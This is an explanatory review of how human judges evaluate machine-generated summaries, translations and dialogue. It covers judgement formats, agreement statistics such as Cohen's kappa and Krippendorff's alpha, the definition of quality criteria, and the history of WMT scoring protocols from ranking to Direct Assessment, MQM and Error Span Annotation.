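# Human evaluation of summaries, machine translations and dialogue: the protocols and how reliable they are

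## What are human judges asked to do, and how is their agreement measured?

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a computer system has written and judge how good it is. Researchers use it for document summaries, machine translations and dialogue, where a system converses with a person. The judges are also known as annotators or raters. The protocol is the full procedure, which covers who judges, what they see, what question they answer, and how their answers become scores. Researchers use the scores to decide which system counts as better. They also use them to assess LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to evaluate text in a person's place. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers that used human evaluation and found that half also used an LLM judge.

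Researchers use human judges to evaluate summaries, translations and dialogue because these tasks have no single right answer. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, attribute the difficulty of evaluation to this open-endedness. A document has many acceptable summaries, and a dialogue system can give several plausible replies to the same message. A translator has less freedom because the source fixes the meaning, but the wording can still vary.

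Older automatic measures get round this by comparing the output with a reference, a text that a person wrote in advance. BLEU, designed for translation, and ROUGE, common for summaries, count the words and word sequences they share. If the reference is "The council approved the repair", then "Councillors backed the work" shares one word with it, while "The council rejected the repair", which means the opposite, shares four out of five. More references help somewhat, but Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, argue that no limited set can cover all the valid outputs, and that the comparison becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended.

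### The forms a judgement can take

A news article might report that a city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to repair a bridge, and a system might summarize it as "The council voted unanimously to repair the bridge."

Judges are most often asked to score a text on a quality criterion, meaning one named property of the text, such as fluency (how natural and grammatical it is). They pick a point on a short labelled scale (a Likert rating, usually 1 to 5) or move a slider from 0 to 100. The summary about the bridge would probably earn a 5 for fluency. A yes/no label takes less effort. For example, judges may be asked whether the article supports everything in the summary. For the bridge summary the answer is no, because the article doesn't support the word "unanimously".

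Annotators can also compare summaries. Given a second summary, "The council agreed on Tuesday to repair the bridge", most people would choose it over the first. With four or five summaries, annotators can rank them all from best to worst or, in a lighter version called best-worst scaling, pick only the best and the worst. Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that comparison can produce higher agreement than scoring but doesn't measure absolute quality, so the preferred summary may still be bad. The work also grows quickly with the number of systems, since ten systems make 45 pairs.

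The remaining forms break the text into pieces. To check content units, someone first lists the facts that a good summary might contain (the council voted for repairs, the repairs are to the bridge, the vote was on Tuesday, the count was 7 to 4), and the annotator ticks those present. The summary about the bridge has two of the four. To mark errors, the annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text and grades its severity. If a German report has *Dienstag* (Tuesday) and the translation has "Thursday", the annotator highlights "Thursday" as a major error. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator also gives each error a category, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. In Error Span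 Annotation (ESA), annotators mark severity without categories and then give a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

A sentence can get full marks for fluency, half marks for content and a "no" on whether it is faithful to its source. No single type of judgement dominates. Mei and colleagues reviewed papers on long texts such as summaries, dialogue and stories, but not translations. Of these papers, 26% used yes/no judgements, 22% pairwise comparison, 22% Likert ratings, 21% other numeric scales, 13% sorting into categories and 3% ranking.

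Each of these answers concerns one segment, such as a sentence, a summary or a reply. A segment-level score is the score for that one segment, and a system-level score is the average over all the segments the system produced. Deciding whether to publish a particular translation requires a segment-level score, but choosing which of two translation systems to buy requires only system-level scores, which are much easier to get right, as shown below.

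Studies also differ in whom they use as judges. Researchers recruit crowd workers through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay them for each small task. Experts are professional translators, linguists, doctors or others who know the subject. Command of the language may be enough to judge the fluency of a news summary, but Celikyilmaz and colleagues point out that annotators judging a sentence that cites one scientific paper in another have to understand both papers. Among papers that describe their annotators, Mei and colleagues found that half used annotators described as domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the paper's own authors, who have a stake in the result.

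### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement measures how similarly different annotators judge the same items. Researchers compute it because if two people read the same summaries under the same instructions and give unrelated answers, those answers reveal little about the summaries. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of the subject from 2008, Artstein and Poesio reason that people who independently produce consistently similar labels have probably understood the guidelines in a similar way. In the review by Mei and colleagues, however, only about half of the papers with more than one annotator reported any agreement figure.

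Percent agreement is the obvious measure: the number of items on which two annotators gave the same answer, divided by the number of items. It takes no account of luck. Two people who flip coins between two labels agree half the time, and with three equally likely labels they agree a third of the time, so a protocol can raise its percent agreement merely by offering fewer options. Luck also grows when one label is much commoner than the other. Suppose two annotators each read 100 summaries and decide whether each is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it:

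| | B: faithful | B: not faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: faithful** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A: not faithful** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 summaries, which sounds respectable. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance. Write P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement to expect if each annotator handed out labels at random but kept to their own overall proportions. Then

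κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Both annotators call 90% of the summaries faithful, so by chance they would agree on "faithful" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the summaries and on "not faithful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement, P_e, is therefore 0.82. Observed agreement is 0.84, so κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Artstein and Poesio defend this low value, which the literature calls a paradox. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. Annotator A flagged ten summaries as unfaithful and B confirmed two of them, a share of 0.2, which a small correction lowers to 0.11. If the study's purpose is to find unfaithful summaries, the two annotators are mostly finding different ones, and the 82 easy cases hide this. If the same 84 agreements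 were split evenly between the two labels, kappa would be 0.68.

Still, a kappa that rests on so few cases is fragile. If the annotators had agreed on four unfaithful summaries instead of two, with each annotator's totals unchanged, it would have been 0.33. *ragR* (2026), a study of software for checking answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents, contains an extreme case. Two annotators labelled 30 statements as supported or not and disagreed on only one, yet kappa was exactly 0 because one of them had answered "supported" every time, which gave no evidence that they could tell the labels apart. Some researchers use Gwet's AC1 instead, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when labels are lopsided. For the 100 summaries, AC1 is about 0.80, while kappa is 0.11. Both numbers are correct, but if a paper reports only one of them and omits the four counts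 in the table, readers can't tell how much the lopsided labels affected it.

Kappa has two further limits. It compares just two annotators, and it counts every disagreement as equally bad, so that a 4 against a 5 on a five-point scale weighs as much as a 1 against a 5. (Weighted versions repair the second limit.) Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed Krippendorff's alpha as the general solution, because it works for any number of annotators, any type of scale, and data with gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form in terms of disagreement:

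α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between answers to the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between answers drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item or annotator. Researchers choose how to measure the disagreement between two answers. For yes/no labels, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ, which gives an alpha of about 0.12 for the 100 summaries. For ratings, researchers usually use the squared difference, so the disagreement is 1 between ratings of 4 and 5, and 16 between ratings of 1 and 5.

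The drawback of this flexibility is that the same answers produce a different alpha when the distance changes. Alpha also depends on how varied the material is. Almaghout and colleagues found human agreement above 0.90 on translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, far higher than for most languages. An estimated 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, so the annotators scored them zero, which took no fine judgement of quality.

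Many studies instead report the correlation between two annotators' scores, which measures whether the scores rise and fall together. A constant gap between the annotators doesn't affect it. If one annotator gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, while alpha, with squared differences, is 0. The gap cancels out when both annotators judge every system, but it distorts the comparison when each judges a different one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends using the intraclass correlation instead. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, and a constant gap lowers some versions of it.

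Error marking needs a different measure because annotators choose where to mark an error as well as how to label it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these statistics, describes the common practice of computing F1, which is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks from both annotators. If one annotator marks four errors, another marks six, and three match, F1 is 0.6. F1 does not correct for chance, and its value depends on how much two marks must overlap to count as a match.

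### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers in this field often treat an alpha above 0.8 as good reliability and one between 0.667 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. These thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Jean Carletta introduced them to computational linguistics in 1996, and Artstein and Poesio recount how researchers there have tried to meet them ever since. Neither number has a mathematical justification, and Artstein and Poesio describe deciding what is adequate as "little more than a black art". Krippendorff offered the lower threshold very cautiously, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a 1977 scale on which anything from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial", so they can accept an agreement of 0.65 that falls below Krippendorff's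 lower threshold.

Agreement between judges of generated text often falls below 0.667, Krippendorff's lower threshold. Almaghout and colleagues found this for nearly every combination of language pair and type of text in data from the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly contest sets the usual protocols for translation. They also doubt that 0.667 is a realistic demand for such a subjective task. The larger problem is that Krippendorff's thresholds concern the reliability of individual labels, while most evaluations of translation or summarisation use only averages.

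### What averaging repairs

Suppose system A is truly 2 points better than system B on a scale from 0 to 100, and each judgement has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If we compare one judgement of A with one of B, A scores higher only about 53% of the time. But the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements. With 1,000 judgements per system, the standard deviation of the error falls to about 0.6 points for each system's average and 0.9 for the difference between them. A then scores higher about 99% of the time, even though the annotators are no more consistent on single items.

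Averaging also raises reliability when several people judge one item. If single ratings have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the mean of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.56 and the mean of ten about 0.81. James therefore separates the reliability of one rating from that of an average, and a paper should state which one it reports.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) shows the effect in real annotations. Three people marked errors in texts that systems had written from tables and other structured data. Alpha was 0.37 at token level (a token is a word or part of one). At system level, it reached 0.81 for incorrect facts. Averaging can only bring out differences that annotators perceive in common, even if faintly, and agreement on "misleading" errors was near zero or negative, which the paper attributes to the subjectivity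 of the category.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If a lenient annotator judges all of system A's output and a strict one judges all of system B's, the difference in strictness biases the comparison, and judging more segments does not reduce that bias. Having every annotator judge every system removes this problem.

Collecting more judgements does not remove a bias that all the annotators share. In the example of the two systems, if B writes smoother prose and every annotator unknowingly gives it 3 extra points for that when asked about accuracy, B will lead by 1 point on average instead of trailing by 2. Each additional judgement will then make the wrong ranking look more certain, and the confidence interval will shrink towards the wrong value. Leniency that raises every system's score equally does not affect the ranking, but a preference for one system can.

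For several years the WMT translation contest relied on Direct Assessment, in which annotators, often crowd workers, give each output one score from 0 to 100. Gehrmann and colleagues report that once machine translation had become good, these scores often ranked human translations below machine output, whereas experts marking errors under MQM ranked the human translations first. Both the annotators and the task changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which change reversed the ranking. Collecting more Direct Assessment scores, however, would not have reversed it.

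Agreement statistics do not reveal such a bias, and may even improve because of it. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers "may well share the same prejudice" and both be wrong. They are also wary of experts, because long-standing collaborators may agree more because they know the purpose of the research than because of the written instructions. James adds that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while amplifying a shared blind spot, and advises researchers to report evidence of validity alongside agreement, such as a comparison with an external reference. The human translations served as such a reference at WMT, giving the organisers a reason to distrust a ranking that more scores from the same annotators would only have confirmed.

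## What do fluency, accuracy and coherence mean to an annotator?

Unless annotators know that fluency and accuracy are separate, they can't keep smooth prose from raising their accuracy scores. The distinction goes back at least to ALPAC (1966), the report of a committee that advised the US government on machine translation. The committee named intelligibility and fidelity to the sense of the original as two major characteristics of a translation, and held that they are independent in principle. A translation can read easily but be wrong, or be accurate but hard to follow, though the committee expected the second case mainly where the original was hard to follow too.

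The psychologist John Carroll tested the pair for the committee. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian work on cybernetics and put their sentences in random order. Raters scored single sentences for intelligibility and for fidelity. Since they never read a passage from start to finish, the scores don't measure whether one sentence led to the next.

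The US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) kept both measures but renamed them fluency and adequacy when it compared translation systems in the early 1990s. For fluency, English speakers rated how well the output read, without seeing the source or a correct translation. For adequacy, which researchers now usually call "accuracy", they judged how much of the meaning of a professional translation they could find in the machine's version. They didn't need to know the source language, but any mistake in the professional translation could lower the machine's score. In a third test, of comprehension, people read a machine translation and answered multiple-choice questions about it.

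### The wording that annotators see

Researchers in summarisation and dialogue adopted some of these words and added others, such as coherence, relevance and consistency. The table paraphrases typical wordings.

| | Translation | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluency** | The sentence reads well in the target language | Each sentence is grammatical and well written | The reply sounds like a person (often called naturalness) |
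| **Accuracy** | The translation keeps the meaning of the source | The source supports everything stated (usually called faithfulness or consistency) | What the system states is true |
| **Coherence** | Not visible in sentences judged singly | The sentences build on one another | The topics come in a sensible order |
| **Relevance** | Rarely asked, since the source fixes the content | The summary selects what is important | The reply is on topic |
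| **Consistency** | A term has the same translation throughout | The facts match those in the source | The system doesn't contradict its earlier statements |

The meaning of "relevance" changes most between tasks. SummEval, a much-used collection of rated news summaries from 2021, defines it for annotators as the selection of important content. In dialogue it has more to do with staying on topic. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) cites a study of counselling dialogues in which Shen and colleagues (2022) asked whether each reply was on topic and relevant to the conversation so far. In a summary of the article about the bridge, a sentence on when the council meeting began would be on topic but probably not important, so it would fit the dialogue definition but probably not SummEval's.

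Papers also sometimes use different words for the same criterion. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions from earlier papers. One definition of "informativeness" is "Is important information captured?", which is close to what SummEval calls relevance. One definition of "faithfulness" and one of "consistency" both concern whether the facts in a text agree with its source.

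Papers from the same year can also mean different things by fluency. Belz and colleagues quote three from 2020 that report it. Yu and colleagues describe the task only as judging the fluency of a question. Van de Cruys asks for text that is grammatical and syntactically well formed, which is grammaticality. Pan and colleagues want text that follows the grammar and "accords with the correct logic", which adds a second criterion. If one system scored 4.2 for fluency in one of these papers and a rival scored 3.9 in another, we could not tell from the scores which is more fluent.

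### How many criteria are there?

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) tried to count the criteria used in human evaluations of natural language generation (NLG). They reviewed all 578 papers published at two NLG conferences between 2000 and 2019, and found 165 that reported a human evaluation. These papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion. For each evaluation, the researchers recorded the criterion's name, its definition and the question put to annotators, where the paper gave them. They then grouped the evaluations by what they appeared to have measured, whatever the paper called it. The papers used 204 different names for what the researchers judged to be 71 distinct criteria.

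The papers didn't define the criterion in 279 of the 478 evaluations (58%), left out the annotators' question in 311 (65%), and didn't name the criterion in 98 (21%). Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria.

Fluency was the name used most inconsistently. Papers that reported it had measured 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and how human the text seemed. Papers that reported readability had measured 10, those that reported coherence 8, and those that reported accuracy 4. Although fluency was among the most common names, only 17 evaluations measured it as the researchers defined it, which was how well a text flows, while 39 measured grammaticality.

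In fifty cases a single question covered between two and four criteria, for example by asking how grammatical and readable a text was. An annotator who reads a grammatical sentence that is hard to read must then decide alone how much weight to give grammar and readability. Howcroft and colleagues point to evidence that such questions make answers vary more.

The figure of 71 is uncertain. When nine of the researchers independently applied their scheme to a separate set of ten papers, Krippendorff's alpha for the choice of criterion was 0.12, and only 0.25 among the five who agreed best with the rest. They attributed this partly to papers that gave too little information and partly to cases where someone matched one name to several criteria. They revised the guidelines again before the final count but didn't run another agreement test. Another team might well have ended with 50 criteria or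 90. I don't think this weakens the main finding, because if specialists who spend 25 to 30 minutes on a paper can't agree on what it measured, ordinary readers can't be expected to know either.

The sample is also skewed towards generating text from data, with 48 papers on that task, 21 on dialogue and 12 on summarisation. Translation isn't among the ten most common tasks.

Later work suggests that the number of names for criteria has kept growing. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract information from papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 7,418 distinct strings naming criteria. This figure overstates the variety because it counts "fluency" and "Fluency" separately. Shimorina and Belz had already proposed a datasheet where researchers record which criteria they used, among other things.

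### Three questions that classify a criterion

Howcroft and colleagues arranged their criteria by asking three questions about each, and the same questions form the top levels of QCET, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, built it from 933 human and automatic evaluations and arrived at 114 criteria. (The extended version lists 111.)

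1. **What type of quality is it?** Correctness means freedom from errors that someone could count, so a text with no errors gets full marks. Goodness has no such ceiling, because a text without faults could still be better. The third type, a feature, has no good end until we know the purpose: complexity is a fault in a simplified text and may be a merit in a story.
2. **Which aspect of the text does it concern?** It can be the form (how the text says something), the content (what it says), or both together.
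3. **What do annotators judge the text against?** They may need only the text itself, or also the input, such as the article behind a summary. They may instead compare it with target outputs, which are examples of the desired result, or with something outside the system, such as the facts of the world or a user's needs.

Fluency is a kind of goodness, since a sentence with no mistakes may still flow better with a different word or a simpler structure. QCET assigns it to the text as a whole because both wording and meaning can interrupt a reader. Annotators can judge it from the text alone. QCET distinguishes fluency from readability because very short, repetitive sentences are easy to read but don't flow.

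Accuracy in translation, in the sense of preserving the source's meaning, gets different answers to all three questions. It is a kind of correctness, because annotators look for errors, such as "Tuesday" translated as "Thursday". It concerns content, and annotators judge it against the input. QCET has an entry called "Translation Accuracy", but defines it as having fewer translation errors of any kind and so classifies it under the text as a whole. Two studies that both measure "accuracy" could therefore differ on whether clumsy word order counts as an error.

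Coherence is a kind of goodness that annotators judge from the text alone, but it is harder to settle which aspect of the text it concerns. If a summary joins two unrelated facts with "therefore", the fault could lie in the wording or in the thought. The conference paper describes coherence as a property of the whole text, but its label for the criterion and its list of examples place it under content. The extended version keeps the label and uses clarity as the example for the whole-text category instead.

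When a paper's name for a criterion, its definition and the question put to annotators point to different criteria, Belz and colleagues go by the question, because that is what annotators answered. For example, a 2018 study by Novikova and colleagues reports "naturalness", but it asked annotators whether a native speaker could have produced an utterance. A native speaker could easily have produced "Is your bank account overdrawn?", but it would be unnatural in the middle of a recipe. Judging naturalness requires a context, and the question gave none, so QCET classifies the criterion as native-speaker likeness.

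### Hard cases

Suppose a summary reads "The council will repair the bridge because it is in perfect condition." The sentence deserves full marks under Van de Cruys's definition of fluency, because the grammar is faultless, but loses some under Pan and colleagues' definition, because the reasoning makes no sense. A sentence that is merely untrue, such as one that gives the wrong day for the vote, should lose no marks under either definition.

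People seem able to judge fluency separately from accuracy when the instructions are clear. Hu and colleagues altered summaries and other short texts so that they contradicted their sources, and annotators given a detailed definition judged the altered texts no less fluent. GPT-3.5, the main LLM judge in the study, lowered its fluency scores by an average of 2.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5 for one kind of contradiction, and its grammaticality scores by almost as much. GPT-4 also confused criteria. These models are now old, but changing only the facts and checking whether the fluency score moves is still a useful test of any LLM judge.

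A summary can be true without being supported by its source. Suppose an article doesn't say when a bridge opened, and the summary correctly adds that it opened in 1932. Howcroft and colleagues distinguish correctness relative to the input from correctness relative to something outside it. The added date fails the first test and passes the second, so an annotator asked whether the summary is "factual" could reasonably answer yes or no.

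"Consistent" is no clearer. In QCET, a text can be consistent with its input as long as it contradicts nothing there, so the date passes. A separate criterion, absence of additions, catches it. Many summarisation researchers, however, use "factual consistency" to mean that the source supports every statement, and then the date fails. (They also distinguish several kinds of unsupported content, which a later section describes.)

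This confusion appears in Yang and colleagues' work, where a language model assigned each criterion name to a QCET entry without seeing the paper's definition. It put "faithfulness" under consistency with the input, but "factual consistency" under factual truth, which annotators judge against the world. It also put "adequacy", the translators' old word for preserved meaning, under relevance. Two people checked a sample of 155 assignments and gave them average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5, so most looked sensible, but a name alone doesn't contain enough information to settle cases like "factual consistency" and "adequacy".

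A faithful translation of an ungrammatical source can score poorly on fluency. Imagine a hurried German message that means, word for word, "I tomorrow not come, am sick." One system reproduces the broken grammar in English, and another writes "I'm not coming tomorrow because I'm ill." If annotators judge fluency from the output alone, as ARPA's did, the first system loses marks for the sender's mistakes. Showing annotators the source wouldn't solve the problem, because fluency is by definition independent of the source.

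The accuracy score depends on what counts as meaning. If meaning covers only the message, both translations do well, though a strict annotator might object that the second one added "because". If it also includes the impression that the sender was rushed or knew little German, the second translation has lost some of the meaning. Belz and colleagues say researchers have to tell annotators how close two meanings must be to count as the same, for example whether a change of tense matters. The tidy version is probably better for a customer-service department but may not be for a court.

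### Do detailed definitions help?

In an early study, Pfafflin (1965) tested how well readers understood human and machine translations and asked them to judge the clarity of single sentences. These tests gave more consistent results than an earlier procedure. Pfafflin attributed the difference to questions that were more precise and limited in scope.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect directly. They took four good texts and damaged each in 18 ways, for example by adding spelling mistakes, swapping sentences or inserting unsupported details. Forty professional annotators compared the damaged and original versions on 11 criteria, and could choose one as better, call them equal or say they were uncertain. The researchers varied how fully they described each criterion to the annotators. The least informative description of fluency said only that it measures whether the text is fluent. The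 most detailed one listed faults such as misspellings, wrong tenses, missing words and repetition.

| Description of the criterion | Agreement | Match with the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare term | 0.72 | 77% |
| Short definition | 0.85 | 86% |
| Standard definition | 0.88 | 90% |
| Detailed definition with faults to look for | 0.90 | 94% |
| Standard definition with a description of each score | 0.86 | 91% |

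Agreement is the average share of the four annotators who chose the most common answer, leaving out "uncertain". It isn't corrected for chance, and four people choosing among three answers can't score below 0.5 unless someone is uncertain, so the gain from 0.72 to 0.90 is larger than it looks. Most of the gain came from the first addition, a short sentence of definition. Adding a description of each score didn't help further, perhaps because the annotators were comparing texts rather than scoring them.

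The experiment is a favourable test, however. It used only four source texts, and the researchers had designed each kind of damage to harm particular criteria. The expected answers also came from the same classification as the definitions, so a better match partly shows that annotators had learned the researchers' scheme. Even so, annotators tended not to penalise repetition, although the detailed definition of fluency mentions it. They told the researchers that it is common and easy to overlook.

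A more detailed definition can also raise agreement by changing the criterion. If a study defines fluency as the absence of grammatical errors, its annotators will probably agree more, but they will be rating grammaticality. QCET avoids this by keeping the names of other criteria out of its definitions. As a result, its definition of fluency is only that a better system produces "more fluent" output, which is almost exactly the bare description that produced the lowest agreement in Hu and colleagues' experiment. QCET adds explanatory notes and sample questions, but a researcher who copied only the definition into the instructions would give annotators very little help.

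Another objection to standard definitions is that criteria should depend on a study's purpose. Howcroft and colleagues call on the field to standardise its terminology, and describe their 71 criteria as a first step towards a standard set. Belz and colleagues standardise the names and definitions but leave the choice of criteria to the researcher. Their example is a system that turns long descriptions of holiday accommodation into short highlights. Its developers might check for added claims and for contradictions with the full description, because both would mislead guests. They wouldn't check for omissions in general, since highlights are meant to leave things out, including drawbacks such as a long distance from the city centre. Leaving out that distance would be an error in a translation of the same description.

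## How are machine translations scored?

Each year, competing systems at WMT translate the same unseen texts, and annotators judge the translations. The organisers have replaced the judging protocol five times since the first contest in 2006, mostly because annotators' answers were too inconsistent or too expensive to collect.

### Five-point scales and ranking, 2006 to 2016

In 2006 and 2007 the participants themselves judged the translations, rating each one on a five-point scale for adequacy, or accuracy, and on another for fluency. Annotators can use such a scale very differently. A strict annotator might give a 3 to a translation with one wrong word, while a lenient one might give it a 4 and keep the 3 for sentences that are hard to follow.

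In 2007 David Vilar and colleagues proposed that annotators only decide which output is better. According to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), this took less effort and produced better agreement than the two ratings, and WMT made ranking its official method in 2008. A strict annotator and a lenient one can give the same answer because only the order matters.

But like any comparison, ranking doesn't measure absolute quality, so a system that comes second two years in a row may have improved a lot or not at all.

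A system's average rank also depends on which systems it is compared with. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive ESA* that when there are too many outputs to show at once, some systems may be compared only with the best ones. Suppose annotators rank three of ten systems at a time. The fourth-best system gets an average rank of 3 if it always appears with the top two, while the eighth-best gets an average rank of 1 if it always appears with the ninth and tenth. Researchers correct for this with statistical models such as TrueSkill, which was designed to rate game players and estimates each system's strength from which systems it beat. The resulting scores are harder to interpret than a plain average.

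### Direct Assessment, 2017 to 2023

In 2013 Yvette Graham and colleagues compared fluency judgements on a five-point scale with judgements on a continuous scale from 1 to 100. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), they argued that a continuous scale removes the effect of each judge's personal preferences and so makes judges more consistent with one another.

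A finer scale doesn't stop a strict annotator from being strict. It does leave that annotator more room to separate good translations from bad ones, and researchers can then adjust for the strictness by standardising each annotator's scores:

z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the score, m is the average of all the scores that this annotator gave, and s is their standard deviation. If a strict annotator gives three translations 20, 40 and 60, the average is 40 and the standard deviation 20. If a lenient one gives them 70, 80 and 90, the average is 80 and the standard deviation 10. After standardisation both have given −1, 0 and 1.

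WMT made Direct Assessment (DA) its official method in 2017. Annotators gave each translation a single score from 0 to 100, mainly for accuracy. The organisers had found the year before that fluency and accuracy scores were highly correlated, and recommended using fluency only to break ties. Researchers and translators compared translations out of English with the source, while crowd workers compared translations into English with a reference translation.

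Standardisation can change which system ranks first. In the 2020 results for Chinese to English, which Freitag and colleagues reproduce, DeepMind's system had the highest raw average (77.96) but came sixth after standardisation, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first. The raw averages spanned only about three points, so small differences in raters' strictness could easily reorder the systems.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily right either. Standardisation assumes that annotators have judged equally good translations on average. If one annotator received mostly good ones, subtracting their high average unfairly lowers those translations' scores. In 2020 annotators generally rated only some of each system's documents, and different ones for different systems. Ratings were also sparse, with only 0.47 per segment for English to German after the organisers removed untrustworthy annotators.

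In 2022 WMT added descriptions of what the scores mean. The organisers adapted them from the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM), which uses a scale from 0 to 6. On that scale, 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, 4 means most of the meaning is kept with few grammar mistakes, 2 means significant parts are missing, and 0 means nonsense. The slider still ran from 0 to 100, and the combination became known as DA+SQM.

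According to Kocmi and colleagues, the labels raised agreement, but the scores still varied so much that each system needed many of them. The problem grew when WMT moved from sentences to whole paragraphs, because annotators had more to weigh up and produced fewer scores in the same time. DA scores also depend more on fluency than on accuracy. In 2023 a human translation came first in only two of eight language pairs, which Kocmi and colleagues treat as a reason to doubt the protocol. (The next section takes up the dispute over whether machines had really caught up.)

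### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

By then another part of WMT, the contest between automatic measures of translation quality, had been using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) as its human standard for two years. MQM is a general framework from two European research projects, and each user chooses the error categories and weights. Freitag and colleagues set out the version that became usual in research. Their annotators were professional translators, who worked as follows:

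1. They read a segment with the rest of the document in view.
2. They highlighted each error, up to a limit of five. If there were more, they chose the five most severe.
3. They assigned each error to a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale (local conventions), and to a subcategory.
4. They marked each error as major (a real translation or grammar error), minor (a smaller imperfection) or neutral (a purely personal objection).

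The annotators didn't give a score. The researchers calculated it by adding up these penalties:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation: the segment is too garbled to mark separate errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A perfect segment scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 25. The researchers averaged the totals from each segment's annotators, then averaged the segment scores to get a score for the system.

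Suppose a German report says that the council decided on Tuesday to have the old bridge *saniert* (repaired or refurbished), and a system writes "The council has decided on Tuesday to let the old bridge be renewed." Two annotators highlight the same three errors. Both mark "has decided" (which should be "decided") and "let" (which should be "have") as minor. They disagree about "renewed". Annotator A thinks it is a slightly odd word for "repaired" and marks it as minor, while Annotator B thinks readers will expect a new bridge and marks it as major. A minor error counts as 1 point and a major error as 5, so A's total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and B's is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. The segment's score is the average, 5.

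The two annotators agree on where all the errors are, yet B's penalty is more than twice A's. How much a disagreement about severity matters depends on the weights. The MQM standard recommends 10 for a major error, which would have given A a penalty of 3 and B a penalty of 12. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10, repeatedly resampling their data, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. WMT (2026) turns errors marked by automatic systems into a score out of 100 by deducting 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. Under that scheme, A's marks would give 92.5 and B's 85.

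One disputed severity rating barely changes a system's average score. In Freitag and colleagues' English to German data, the best two machine systems scored 2.02 and 2.25. Each score is an average over 1,418 segments with three annotators per segment, so changing one mark from minor to major moves it by less than 0.001. Closing the gap between the two systems would take about 245 such changes, all against the leading system.

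Adding up error penalties can make a longer text score worse than a shorter one translated equally well. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a segment that loses 10 points for two major errors. If the source repeats the same text and the translation repeats the same errors, the penalty is 20 points, although the translation is no worse. Annotators may also have to mark a single mistake in several places. About 31% of the segments in the 2023 MQM data had no errors marked, so they all received the same score.

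MQM is also expensive. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that trained experts cost up to twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers, and that a segment judged with MQM costs up to ten times as much as one scored with DA+SQM. For many smaller languages, such experts may not be available.

### Error Span Annotation, from 2024

Kocmi and colleagues designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) to keep the highlighting but drop the categories, which annotators need special training to use. The annotator highlights every problem in the translation and marks it as minor, such as a clumsy phrase, or major, such as a changed meaning. The annotator uses a separate tag for anything the translation has left out. With the marks still visible, the annotator then gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100.

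The system's score is the average of its segment scores. The error marks don't count towards it, but making them gets annotators to look for errors before choosing a number. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The auxiliary verb was wrong too, so the annotator marked the same error in two places. The annotator gave the segment 70, whereas a formula that counts marks would have penalised the mistake twice.

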